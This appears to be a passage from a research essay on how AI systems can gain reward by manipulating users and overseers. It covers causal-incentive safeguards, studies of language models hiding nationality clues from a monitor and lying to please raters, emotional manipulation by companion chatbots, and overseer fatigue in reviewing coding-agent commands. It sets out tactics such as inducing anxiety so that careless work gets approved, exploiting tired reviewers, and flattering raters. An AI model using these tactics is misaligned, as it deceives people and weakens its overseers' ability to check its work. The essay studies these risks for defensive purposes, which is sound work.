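Proving that a state is stable is much harder than proving that it is unstable, which takes only one example of ordinary behaviour that causes harm. A manipulable state can't be stable under every possible behaviour, because a system might do by accident what a manipulator would do on purpose. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that stability is a matter of degree and depends on the facts of each case. They suggest that it may be reasonable to assume stability for political preferences, which already withstand pressure from many sides. The assumption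 seems less reasonable for tiredness, since a system that writes long reports only to be thorough will still wear out its overseer.

Ward and colleagues note that, for the same reason, path-specific objectives don't help against echo chambers. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives for systems whose users' preferences can change, and found that each either allowed undesirable influence or was too cautious to be practical. They group path-specific objectives with others that judge actions by how preferences would have developed without the system, and show that Derek's problem can arise with this group too. Their definition of an incentive is broader than the one in the path test, because it includes any change that every optimal policy would cause, even as a side effect.

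### Choosing what to protect

Path-specific objectives also depend on which states designers classify as delicate and which as robust. In the example of the alarming report, suppose the baseline is the plain report, with a judged quality of 0.8 and no alarm. The table shows how the scores change with that classification.

| Delicate states | Plain report | Alarming report | System's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
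| None | 0.68 | 0.76 | Alarming |
| Alarm | 0.68 | 0.56 | Plain |
| Judged quality | 0.68 | 0.88 | Alarming |
| Both | 0.68 | 0.68 | Indifferent |

If alarm stays in the robust part, the system still prefers the alarming report. Declaring alarm delicate reverses the choice. But a partial safeguard can strengthen the incentive to manipulate. If the designers protect only the overseer's judgement of quality, the alarming report is no longer penalised for being badly argued, and its lead grows from 0.08 to 0.20.

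Suppose designers haven't thought of alarm, but they fit their simulation to real approval data that includes some alarming reports. The direct arrow from report to approval will then include alarm's effect on approval, and the objective will reward that effect like any other permitted effect.

Protecting everything isn't a solution either, because the system then has no reason to write a good report. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, tested this kind of safeguard in two simple games. In one, a weak player could avoid attack by pretending to be strong. A path-specific objective that ignored all influence on the opponent made the player honest. In the other, the agent could earn reward only by influencing another player's guess, so with the same safeguard it learned nothing. Their alternative, which checks whole policies and rejects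 deceptive ones, found the best honest policy in both games. But it needs a known safe policy to start from, and it checks every possible situation, which may be impractical outside small games.

### When loyalty is a lever

In the recommender test, Farquhar and colleagues treated loyalty as robust because they considered it acceptable to win loyalty through good service. The system therefore kept its incentive to build loyalty, and loyalty changed at about the same rate with or without the safeguard.

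In the simulation, users become loyal only by clicking on articles. Real people may also return out of habit or because they feel they can't do without a service. If so, a system can exploit these motives without changing anyone's preferences, and the safeguard will count the resulting visits as legitimate reward. The simulation can't show whether protecting preferences would push a system towards this strategy, because its recommender could build loyalty only by choosing articles.

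*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* illustrates how far such a strategy could go. In its smallest example, where influence over a person ranges from 0 to 1, an adviser that values the next round at 0.6 times the present one stops building influence at 1/3. If it values the next round at 0.9 times the present one, it continues to 8/9.

Declaring loyalty delicate would remove the reward for cultivating dependence, but also the reward for service good enough to bring people back. To remove only the first, designers would need separate nodes for satisfaction and dependence. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that deciding what is delicate is partly an ethical question, and that psychological states can be hard to observe.

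### Language models

Since 2024, researchers have applied related ideas to language models. *MONA* rewards each step according to how useful an overseer expects it to be later, without using the actual outcome. In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to approve them. The model learned to hide clues to nationality in the rewritten text when trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, but not when trained with MONA.

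But the hidden clues returned when the reward for rewriting came from a frozen copy of the decision-maker. The model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary, and the frozen copy responded to that tone. Freezing a model of a person could fail in the same way if the frozen model still responds to fear or flattery. *MONA* also acknowledges that its method leaves an incentive to manipulate whoever gives the approval and can't prevent sycophancy within a single answer. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) says the main difficulty for recommenders is building an approval signal that tracks real value to the user instead of engagement.

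In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) address a person's hopes about the future. They trained Llama models to advise simulated shoppers, who rated the advice before learning how their purchases turned out. Satisfaction rose during training while the real value of the purchases fell below zero. One model falsely told a customer that two products had the 8K resolution the customer wanted. They propose showing the evaluator a simulated outcome of each purchase before asking for a rating. This made the advice more truthful and raised the real value of the purchases.

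The methods in *MONA* and *RLHS* conflict, because *RLHS* relies on feedback based on outcomes, which *MONA* warns can bring back manipulation over several steps. The remedy in *RLHS* also protects only the evaluator's prediction of the outcome. The evaluator still remembers the conversation when giving the rating, so a model could gain from charm or flattery.

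## Can an AI system gain by changing how people feel?

An AI system can gain by changing how people feel if those feelings affect their behaviour and their behaviour affects the system's reward. Everitt and colleagues mention this possibility for recommenders, and the path test will detect it in any diagram that has a node for the emotion and the necessary arrows. But analysts may not think to draw the node, partly because calm people tend to underestimate how strongly emotion affects behaviour.

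### Mediators and moderators

In the alarming report example, alarm was a mediator that raised approval by the same amount regardless of the report's quality. An emotion can also be a moderator, which changes how much other considerations count. For example, an anxious overseer might read less critically and approve weak reports almost as readily as strong ones.

The following invented numbers show how this could work. Approval depends on judged quality, q, but anxiety changes the formula.

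| Overseer | Probability of approval | Careful report (q = 0.8) | Careless report (q = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.2 + 0.6q | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| Anxious | 0.5 + 0.2q | 0.66 | 0.56 |

Suppose that writing a careful report also lowers the system's reward by 0.15 because it takes longer. With a calm overseer, the system earns 0.53 for a careful report and 0.38 for a careless one, so it should be careful. With an anxious overseer, it earns 0.51 for a careful report and 0.56 for a careless one. The system therefore earns the most by making the overseer anxious and then writing a careless report.

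An analyst could easily miss this strategy in past data. If the overseer has seen only careful reports, anxiety slightly lowers approval in the records, from 0.68 to 0.66, and the analyst would conclude that the system has no reason to cause anxiety.

Mediators and moderators look the same in a causal influence diagram. Each is a node with an arrow to approval, plus an arrow from the system's decision if the system can affect the emotion. The graph doesn't show the interaction between anxiety and quality, which appears only in the function for approval. An analyst who draws the right graph but adds up the effects of quality and anxiety will still predict the wrong behaviour.

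A system that can detect anxiety but not cause it can still exploit it, as with the overseer's tiredness. Everitt and colleagues use a separate concept for this, the response incentive, which exists when every optimal policy responds to changes in a variable. An analyst tests for it by removing any arrow into the decision that carries no useful information, then looking for a directed path from the variable to the decision. Everitt and colleagues use the test to check whether a university's grade predictor would respond to applicants' race. The test would also flag an overseer's anxiety, provided the diagram shows that the system can detect it, perhaps from the wording of the overseer's messages.

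### Why calm people underestimate emotion

The economist George Loewenstein developed an influential account of emotions as moderators. Loewenstein (1996), in *Out of Control*, discusses "visceral factors", which include hunger, pain, drug cravings, moods and emotions. They are usually unpleasant in themselves, and they change how much a person wants other things. Loewenstein writes the total value of a plan as

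$$U = \sum_t u\big(v_1(x_{t1}, \alpha_{t1}, t), \ldots, v_n(x_{tn}, \alpha_{tn}, t)\big)$$

Here x_ti is how much of good i the person consumes at time t, α_ti is the strength of the visceral factor that affects it, and v_i is the resulting value. For example, a meal is worth more to someone who is hungry. The function u compares goods of different kinds.

Loewenstein argues that people handle weak visceral factors sensibly, but that stronger ones narrow attention to whatever would bring relief, to the present moment and to the person's own needs. Tastes are fairly stable, whereas visceral factors change quickly and depend predictably on circumstances. This makes them an obvious target for anyone who wants to influence a decision. Loewenstein observes that high-pressure salespeople and con artists insist on immediate action, presumably because they know the feelings they arouse will fade.

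People who are calm underestimate how much strong emotion would change their behaviour, a bias now known as the hot-cold empathy gap. Loewenstein cites a 1984 study in which most expectant mothers said they would rather give birth without anaesthesia. Most changed their minds once labour began, even among women who had given birth before. Loewenstein thinks this happens because people remember the circumstances of a strong feeling but can rarely bring back the feeling itself. People make the same mistake when they predict how others would behave.

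Knowing the facts may not close this gap. In another study Loewenstein describes, participants learned the results of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which most people delivered what they believed were powerful electric shocks because an experimenter told them to. Most participants still thought they personally would have refused. This evidence is less direct because pressure from an authority is not clearly an emotion.

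Designers who draw a diagram at their desks are probably calmer than some of the people it represents, so they could leave out an emotion or understate its effect. Applying Loewenstein's claims to designers is an inference, because he was writing about everyday decisions and presented his claims as tentative. If the inference is right, designers should measure how emotion affects users instead of trusting their own sense of it.

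### Systems told to manipulate

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) distinguishes between manipulative efficacy, which is how far a system changes people's beliefs and behaviour, and manipulative propensity, which is how the system tends to behave. Researchers can measure efficacy by instructing a model to manipulate people, but this can't show that the model would have learned to manipulate them from its training reward.

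Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, ran an experiment with 233 people and three agents based on the language model GPT-4o. A neutral agent was instructed to help the user. A manipulative agent was instructed to steer the user covertly towards a particular harmful option. Under its prompt, it earned 100 points if the user chose that option, 50 for any other harmful choice and none for the best choice. A third agent had the same goal and a list of psychological tactics.

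Participants considered hypothetical scenarios about either purchases or emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each scenario had one good option and three harmful ones. For the emotional problems, the harmful options were withdrawing, venting and blaming oneself. Participants rated all four options before and after a conversation of at least ten turns. The table shows how often they switched to a harmful option.

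| Agent | Financial decisions | Emotional decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% |
| Manipulative | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| Manipulative, with listed tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

The paper's abstract gives different financial figures for two of the agents, 35.8% for the neutral one and 62.3% for the manipulative one without the list. The gap is large with either set of figures, so the experiment is good evidence that a language model can change people's stated choices when someone tells it to.

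The experiment by Sabour and colleagues is much weaker evidence about emotion. Its "emotional" scenarios involved decisions about emotional problems, but participants rated their preferences and confidence rather than their feelings. The agent with the list tried to induce pleasure in 45.8% of its replies about emotional problems, but it caused no more harmful switches than the agent without the list. People were also less likely to switch to a harmful option in the emotional scenarios than in the financial ones. Sabour and colleagues suggest that people rely more on their own intuition for emotional problems and trust AI too much on financial questions.

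### Emotion and engagement

Social media provides better evidence about what optimisation produces. The main feed on Twitter, now X, ranked posts by how likely a user was to engage with them, for example by replying, reposting or lingering. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested the effects of this ranking with 806 American users in February 2023. The researchers collected the first ten posts that the algorithm would have shown each user and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. Each user then rated both sets of posts, mixed in random order.

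The algorithm's posts expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger and made readers 0.27 standard deviations angrier. For political posts, the differences were 0.75 and 0.37. Readers also felt slightly more sadness, anxiety and happiness. Milli and colleagues had predicted that readers would feel happier and less angry, because they assumed that platforms choose algorithms that keep people coming back.

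Users didn't especially want the angrier posts. They liked the algorithm's selection slightly more overall (by 0.06 standard deviations) but valued its political posts less (by 0.18). When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the same posts by whether users said they wanted to see such posts, the new selection made readers less angry.

These results support an arrow from an engagement-trained system's choice of posts to its users' anger. They don't show that the anger itself increased engagement. People may reply most to posts on divisive subjects and happen to find those posts infuriating. In that case anger would be a side effect, and the algorithm would have no instrumental control incentive on it. An experiment would have to vary anger and measure engagement to tell whether anger is a cause of engagement or a side effect. The study also can't show whether the anger lasted.

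*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) comes closer to testing whether emotion affects engagement. It examines what chatbots in companion apps, which offer friendship, romance or emotional support, do when a user says goodbye. Most of these apps earn money from subscriptions, advertising or in-app purchases, so their makers benefit when users stay longer.

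In the first part of the research, GPT-4o played the user. It exchanged four pairs of messages with a chatbot and then said goodbye, and the researchers collected 200 replies to the goodbye from each of six apps. On five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies were emotionally manipulative, with rates ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. Some of these replies made the user feel guilty for leaving, while others hinted that the user would miss something. The sixth app, a wellness app called Flourish, produced none.

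In an experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, 1,161 people chatted with a custom-built chatbot for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. The chatbot gave each person one of six randomly assigned replies. After a neutral goodbye, people sent 0.23 more messages on average and stayed for 16 seconds. After "before you go, I want to say one more thing", they sent 3.60 more messages and stayed for 98 seconds. Needy and coercive replies also kept people in the conversation, but for less time.

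The researchers also asked people how they felt when they read the reply. Curiosity partly explained the effect of the reply that hinted at something more to come. Anger partly explained the increase in messages after all five manipulative replies, but not the increase in time spent. Enjoyment and guilt explained neither increase. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued, about three quarters of people repeated that they wanted to leave. A system rewarded for the number of messages would therefore gain when a user wrote back to complain.

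In a second experiment, with 1,160 people, the hint raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points on a 100-point scale but left enjoyment unchanged. The hint worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen.

The evidence that the replies worked through emotion is weaker than the evidence that they worked. De Freitas and colleagues assigned the replies at random but couldn't do the same with people's emotions. People also rated their feelings only after the chat ended, so the rest of the conversation could have affected their ratings. And anyone who wanted to know what the chatbot had to say needed to write back, so even mild curiosity may account for some of the extra messages.

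Whether a system gains from these tactics also depends on the period over which its reward is measured. In another study, 1,137 people each read one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The average rating was 74 out of 100 for a coercive reply, 46 for a neutral one and 43 for the curiosity-bait hint. If these stated intentions predict behaviour, a reward for long-term retention would discourage coercion but not curiosity bait.

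De Freitas and colleagues found manipulative replies in apps whose makers had a commercial reason to want them, but leave open whether the replies came from optimisation for engagement, developers' instructions or an unplanned effect of fine-tuning. Milli and colleagues studied a system that did optimise for engagement, but didn't test whether anger caused that engagement. Neither study shows that one deployed system's decisions changed people's emotions and that this change increased its reward, though together they make that sequence plausible.

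### Warning people about manipulation

People often fail to notice manipulation on their own. In the experiment by Sabour and colleagues, at least three quarters of the participants who talked to the manipulative agents found them helpful. In the emotional scenarios, fewer than 10% volunteered that the agent seemed to have another motive.

Knowing about a tactic could weaken its effect. Smith, Eslami and colleagues tested this in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) with 488 people who asked an AI agent for advice. The researchers adapted the agent from *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), which studied how assistants with hidden incentives change people's beliefs. The agent's instructions were to pursue a harmful aim without revealing it, such as steering someone who asked about money towards high-risk decisions.

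About half of the participants used an interface called DISARM. After the agent's third reply, DISARM warned them that the agent could be manipulative. It then labelled each manipulative reply as emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Participants could open a reply to see the manipulative phrase, an explanation of the tactic and the hidden aim it might serve. People's beliefs moved 3.3 points out of 100 towards the agent's aim with DISARM, compared with 15.3 points without it.

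A real product would struggle to provide the same protection. The labels came from the agent's own plan for each reply, which a user's software normally couldn't see. When Smith and colleagues tried to detect tactics from the text alone, their classifier's labels barely agreed with those of two human annotators, who agreed only moderately with each other. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of emotion, because DISARM exposed other kinds of pressure and the agent's hidden aim at the same time.

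Simpler warnings have had mixed results. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that a chatbot persuaded people less when they were told about its persuasive intent before discussing a policy issue with it. Of the 497 people who received this disclosure, 79% remembered it. A label that says only that the chatbot is an AI seems to add little, since 98% of people who saw no label already knew. But *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), which tested five models on 2,012 people in a shopping task, concluded that labels like those on existing shopping sites were not enough for people to recognise the persuasion. Warnings may need to be specific and well timed, but these experiments differ in too many ways to establish that.

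Warnings also don't remove the causal link from message to belief. Even with DISARM, about 40% of users' messages showed no resistance, and fewer than 5% challenged the agent's motives. A system that earned reward from users with such an interface could still gain by finding tactics that the labels missed.

### When fear is warranted

An AI system may sometimes have good reason to affect people's emotions, because emotions carry information. Loewenstein points out that pain warns of injury, and that parents of children who can't feel pain have to watch them constantly. In *The Heat of the Moment*, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2007) model choice as an interaction between emotion and deliberation, and also reject the view that emotion only makes decisions worse.

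An emotional appeal can also help people act on what they already believe. Loewenstein notes that doctors who specialise near the lungs tend to give up smoking. Most doctors understand the dangers of smoking, but seeing blackened lungs every day probably makes these doctors feel those dangers more often and more strongly. A graphic warning on a cigarette packet could work the same way, and few people would call it manipulation.

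A good objection to any safeguard that forbids all emotional influence is that alarm is sometimes warranted. For example, a path-specific objective that scored every report as though the overseer had stayed calm would remove the reward for raising warranted alarm about a gas leak. The overseer's calm judgement is also an imperfect standard, because a calm person may underestimate how bad the danger would feel.

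A diagram needs separate nodes for the hazard, the person's belief about it and their fear if analysts are to distinguish a warranted warning from an exploitative one. In a warranted warning, the hazard affects the message, the message informs the person's belief, and the belief causes fear. An exploitative message can cause fear directly through its tone or imagery, whether or not there is a hazard. Most frightening messages cause fear in both ways, so the analyst also needs the functions that relate the nodes, which show how much of the fear comes from the belief and how much comes directly from the message.

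The response incentive is a partial test. Suppose the system knows whether there is a gas leak, and the overseer approves alarming reports 76% of the time and plain ones 68% of the time either way. The system then does best by always raising the alarm, so it has no incentive to respond to whether there is a leak. If the overseer instead checked for a leak and approved false alarms only 40% of the time, the system would do best by raising the alarm only when the leak was real. But this test wouldn't catch a system that exaggerated a real leak, and how frightened someone ought to be is partly a value judgement.

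Manipulation is usually covert, so the diagram also needs a node for whether the person understands what the system is trying to do. The purpose of a cigarette warning is obvious, but a user who is about to leave may not realize that a chatbot is hinting at a secret, possibly an invented one, to keep them talking.

A system whose reward counts only the immediate response can make even a legitimate appeal too strong. Loewenstein describes a 1953 experiment with lectures on dental hygiene that aroused minimal, moderate or strong fear. The more frightening lectures seemed at first to make people more vigilant, but a week later the most frightening had affected behaviour least and the mildest had affected it most. A system would therefore choose the most frightening lecture if it were rewarded for the audience's immediate reaction, and the mildest if it were rewarded for how people looked after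 their teeth a week later.

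## What happens when overseers tire?

Checking an AI system's work takes attention, so the system can weaken an overseer's judgement without frightening, flattering or deceiving them. Psychologists have studied three ways in which a heavy load of checking could lead to mistakes. The first is the vigilance decrement, in which people detect fewer rare events the longer they spend on a monitoring task, and the evidence for it is strong. The second is overload, which occurs when work arrives faster than a person can handle it and is partly a matter of arithmetic. The third is decision fatigue, the idea that making many decisions wears people out and makes their later decisions worse, which is in serious doubt.

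### Watching for rare events

In 1943, the psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying why British radar operators were missing German submarines. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting laboratory test, in which people watched a clock hand that moved in regular steps and reported the occasional double jump. Over two hours, their detection rate fell steeply in the first half hour and more slowly after that.

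Mackworth also looked for ways to prevent the decline. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or even eliminate it. Urging people to pay special attention made no difference.

Many later experiments, though not all, have found the same decline. Hemmerich and colleagues note that the smooth curve describes groups better than individuals, whose attention rises and falls less regularly. One critic, Hancock, argues that the decline arises largely because laboratories impose dull tasks on people. But Hemmerich and colleagues point to studies of automated driving in which people monitoring the car became worse at detecting critical events, though they also cite a study of mammogram reading that found no loss of sensitivity over time, perhaps because a missed cancer matters far more than a missed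 jump of a clock hand.

Researchers disagree about why detection declines. Some think demanding tasks exhaust a limited mental resource, while others think dull tasks let the mind wander. Experiments support both accounts, since detection can suffer when a task is very hard or very easy. In one study, performance held up only at intermediate difficulty, but later work has not always reproduced this. Klein and Feltmate doubt that any single theory will explain all the results.

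Even a rested overseer can get more requests than they can check. An overseer who needs two minutes to check a request can check 30 an hour. If 60 arrive each hour, half get no proper check. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that AI agents make this likely because they produce plans, reasoning and actions faster than people can review them. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, likewise warns that groups of agents can overwhelm human oversight.

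### The trouble with decision fatigue

The idea of decision fatigue grew out of a theory called ego depletion, which holds that self-control draws on a limited supply. In a typical experiment, one group does a task that demands self-control and another does an easier one, then both do a second task that demands self-control. If the first group does worse on the second task, researchers conclude that the first task depleted the supply.

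The evidence for ego depletion, the idea that using self-control temporarily weakens it, is weaker than it first appeared. Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016), in *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications*, recall that their own meta-analysis of published experiments found a medium-sized effect of 0.62 standard deviations. When another team corrected for the tendency of small studies to be published only when they find an effect, the estimate fell to nearly zero. A preregistered study, *No Evidence of the Ego-Depletion Effect across Task Characteristics and Individual Differences*, also failed to find the effect. A later project tested it in many laboratories at once, but Englert and Bertrams (2021), in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion*, argued that even this project did not settle the question.

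The most famous evidence from outside the laboratory comes from Israeli parole hearings. Judges were much more likely to grant parole at the start of the day or just after a food break. The researchers suggested that tired judges defaulted to refusing parole, the easier and safer choice. *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2025) summarises the dispute that followed. Critics mainly argued that the study had overestimated the effect. One unpublished replication found a weaker effect, and later studies of judges have had mixed results. A general worry about such studies is that cases may not be heard in random order. If stronger cases tend to come first, the schedule alone can produce a pattern that looks like fatigue.

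Andersson and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by studying a Swedish medical advice line that assigns callers to nurses more or less at random. They fixed their hypotheses and methods before they had access to the data, which covered 231,076 calls and 174 nurses. They compared nurses from two shifts that overlapped in the afternoon, when those on the morning shift had worked for 6.5 hours on average and those on the afternoon shift for about half an hour. They also compared calls just before and just after a break.

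Tired nurses neither gave their usual rating more often nor rated cases as more urgent, though both should have happened if decision fatigue were real. In all four main tests, the data were at least 22 times more likely if fatigue had no effect than if it had the predicted one. A researcher could easily have drawn the opposite conclusion from the same records, because nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around 8 a.m. and 19.3% at around 6 p.m. Andersson and colleagues attribute this increase mainly to different kinds of calls at different times of day.

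This is strong evidence against decision fatigue as a general law. It is weaker evidence about oversight of AI, because the nurses were talking to patients rather than watching for rare faults, and the study didn't measure whether their ratings were correct. Some researchers still treat the effect as real. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* covers 23 articles. One analyzed 605,835 earnings forecasts and found that analysts became less accurate as they issued more forecasts in a day. Most studies in this field, however, looked for patterns in old records without a hypothesis set in advance.

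### What reviewers of a coding agent missed

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. In August 2026, the company announced that an automated check called auto mode would replace these requests by default for most individual subscribers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) presents the evidence for this change, including an experiment on how well people review commands.

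Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked in a test environment and knew someone was evaluating them, but not what for. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, so approving it did no harm.

Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, blocked the command. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after seeing 50 or more requests.

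The fall from 17% to 5% fits a vigilance decrement but doesn't prove one. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures compare different people. Testers who approve requests without reading them get through more requests, so careless testers may have been more common in the later group. Anthropic doesn't report how many testers were in each group or whether the timing of the dangerous command was random.

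Fatigue also doesn't explain most of the failures. If the testers had kept catching 17% of dangerous commands, as they did early on, they would have caught about 179 instead of 143 and still missed 874. Most testers seem to have approved requests with little scrutiny from the start. Similarly, real users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, though most of those requests are probably safe.

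The company had an interest in the result because it wanted to replace human review with its own product. The testers had no code of their own at risk, which may have made them less careful than real users, but knowing that someone was evaluating them could have made them more careful.

Independent evidence from work with AI is less direct. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) identifies approval fatigue, in which people get used to confirmation requests and stop reading them, as a weakness of asking people to approve each action. But for this it relies on statements by two AI companies, one of which is Anthropic. The studies of automated driving are independent and do show a decline, though a driver watching a road is doing a different job from a programmer reading commands. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne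 and colleagues, 2026) mentions a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in one day, more than three times the usual number, but a single case can't show that the workload caused the error.

### Seeing less or objecting less

A lower catch rate can mean that reviewers have become worse at telling dangerous commands from harmless ones, or that they have become less ready to object. Signal detection theory separates these two possibilities. It assumes that each command gives the reviewer an impression of danger, which varies by chance. Harmless commands give an average impression of 0 and dangerous ones an average of d′, both with a standard deviation of 1. The reviewer objects when the impression is stronger than some threshold, k. Then

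$$P(\text{catch}) = 1 - \Phi(k - d'), \qquad P(\text{false alarm}) = 1 - \Phi(k)$$

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The distance d′ is the reviewer's sensitivity, and the threshold k is their criterion.

Suppose reviewers initially catch 17% of dangerous commands and wrongly block 3% of harmless ones. The 3% is invented. The table shows three changes that would each reduce the catch rate to 5%.

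| Reviewer | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (k) | Dangerous commands caught | Harmless commands blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the session | 0.93 | 1.88 | 17% | 3% |
| Later, less ready to object | 0.93 | 2.57 | 5% | 0.5% |
| Later, less able to tell them apart | 0.24 | 1.88 | 5% | 3% |
| Later, reads 29% of requests and approves the rest | 0.93 when reading | 1.88 when reading | 5% | 0.9% |

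Catch rates alone can't distinguish these reviewers, and Anthropic doesn't report how often its testers blocked harmless commands. It could have measured this, because testers saw many harmless requests. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports both kinds of error for an earlier version of the company's automated check, which missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised and blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary ones.

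An overseer who can't tell dangerous commands from harmless ones needs a different remedy from one who has stopped reading. A clearer display might help the first, but it won't help the second.

Psychologists have argued since the early 1960s about whether people lose sensitivity over time or become less ready to object. Klein and Feltmate describe a 1995 meta-analysis of 138 experimental conditions, most of which showed a loss of sensitivity. Thomson and colleagues later objected that many such losses could be an illusion. Skinner and Giesbrecht explain why in *Beyond detection rate* (2025). When people become less ready to object, false alarms should fall along with catches. But if people make almost no false alarms to begin with, only catches can fall noticeably, which looks like a loss of sensitivity.

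Some recent analyses find that people adopt a stricter criterion and have more lapses of attention, with little evidence that they lose sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate accept that some reported losses of sensitivity are artefacts but think it would be wrong to dismiss them all.

### Attention as a stock

For incentive analysis, the important question is whether the AI system's own behaviour affects the overseer's attention. One simple model treats attention as a stock, which requests drain and rest restores:

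$$A_{t+1} = \min\{1,\ \max\{0,\ A_t - c\,n_t h_t + r\,b_t\}\}$$

Here A_t is the overseer's attention at the start of period t, on a scale from 0 to 1. In that period, n_t is the number of requests, h_t is their average difficulty, and b_t is the time the overseer spends resting. The constant c sets how fast attention drains, and r sets how fast it recovers.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an overseer with attention A catches a flawed piece of work with probability 0.8A and otherwise approves it. If the system's best policy leaves attention at 0.5, the overseer approves flawed work 60% of the time. If attention instead took the value it would have under some other decision, say 0.9, the rate would be 28%. Because this change in attention changes expected approval, the system has an instrumental control incentive on the overseer's attention.

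In the diagram, a path runs from the system's decision through the overseer's attention to approval. This path exists even if every message is true and every request is reasonable, because attention depends on how much there is to check and how hard it is to check. A safeguard that looked only for false or emotive messages would miss it, and so will an analyst who treats the overseer's tiredness as random noise.

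Treating attention as a stock that runs down is a simplification. In Mackworth's experiments, a telephone call or some feedback could restore performance without a long rest, which suggests that attention isn't simply used up. According to one theory, people keep the same mental resources but gradually lose control over where those resources go. The path test doesn't depend on which theory is right, because it requires only that the system's output affects how carefully the overseer reads, and that careful reading affects approval.

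Whether the system gains from a tired overseer depends on what tired overseers do. Claude Code users mostly approve its requests, so a system rewarded for approval could gain when they pay less attention. If tired overseers instead refused whatever they hadn't examined, as the parole judges supposedly did, the system would do better to keep them alert. The path test flags attention in both cases, so it doesn't show whether the system gains from tiredness.

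Zhang and colleagues model an AI system that classifies some images itself and passes others to a human expert. Each case the expert handles adds to their cumulative workload. Their accuracy first rises as they warm up and then falls. In one example curve, accuracy starts at 80%, peaks at 95% and declines towards 50%, with no recovery until the next session. The system's choice about one image therefore affects how well the expert will judge later ones.

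The system in this model earns reward when the final answer is correct, whoever gives it, so it gains by saving the expert's attention for the cases where that attention helps most. In tests on four sets of images, it outperformed systems that assumed the expert never tired. The experts were simulated, so the tests show that planning for fatigue helps if people tire in roughly this way, but add no evidence that they do.

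The system gains from a lasting effect on the overseer only if its reward counts later approvals, as with the flattering cover note. Mitchell and colleagues describe a slower route, in which developers use approvals from tired overseers as training data. The next model then learns to produce whatever those overseers accepted, such as confident summaries that are easy to skim, even if no developer intends this. The argument is plausible, but their position paper doesn't test it.

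### Rest, rotation and fewer decisions

Rest has the best experimental support, at least for monitoring. Besides Mackworth's half-hour breaks, Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment in which 30-second interruptions every five minutes greatly reduced the decline in detection. Hemmerich and colleagues report that rest can at least partly restore vigilance, and that people also do better when they control the pace of the task. But the Swedish nurses' ratings were much the same before and after breaks, so the benefit may not extend to work that already keeps people engaged. Rest is also unlikely to reverse a decline in scrutiny that develops over months as a reviewer comes to trust a system.

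The case for rotation is more speculative. Mitchell and colleagues propose moving overseers between tasks and dividing long reviews into shifts, but test neither idea. Mackworth's results suggest that time away from a monitoring task helps, but they don't show that switching to a different reviewing task would help in the same way.

Asking for fewer, larger decisions may help more. Claude Code's users reject 39% of its plans, compared with 3% of requests to run a single command. This suggests that people read plans more carefully, but it doesn't show that they catch more dangers, since someone may reject a safe plan just because they want a different feature. In the stock model, larger decisions reduce n but raise h, so they save attention only if total checking falls. Approving a plan also doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced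 developers treated a coding agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do.

Automated checks can further reduce the number of decisions people make, but people then depend on the checks for everything they no longer see. Auto mode handles most commands and returns to manual approval after it has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic warned that the earlier version was no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, and still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

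Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors to test whether reviewers are still paying attention. Indirect evidence supports this, since feedback helped Mackworth's observers and a 1969 experiment found that people caught a larger share of targets when targets were more common. But they also raised more false alarms, so planted errors may make reviewers object more often without making them better at telling good work from bad. An organisation could also add reviewers, but they can tire too.

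None of these measures removes the system's incentive by itself. A tired overseer who takes a break will catch more flaws, but the path through attention remains if the system can still affect how much they have to check afterwards. Designers can weaken that path by setting the number of requests and the timing of breaks themselves, so that neither depends on the system's behavior. The system would still affect how hard each request is to check, and designers can't fix that in advance because some honest work is hard to review.

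## How do trust and habit become leverage over time?

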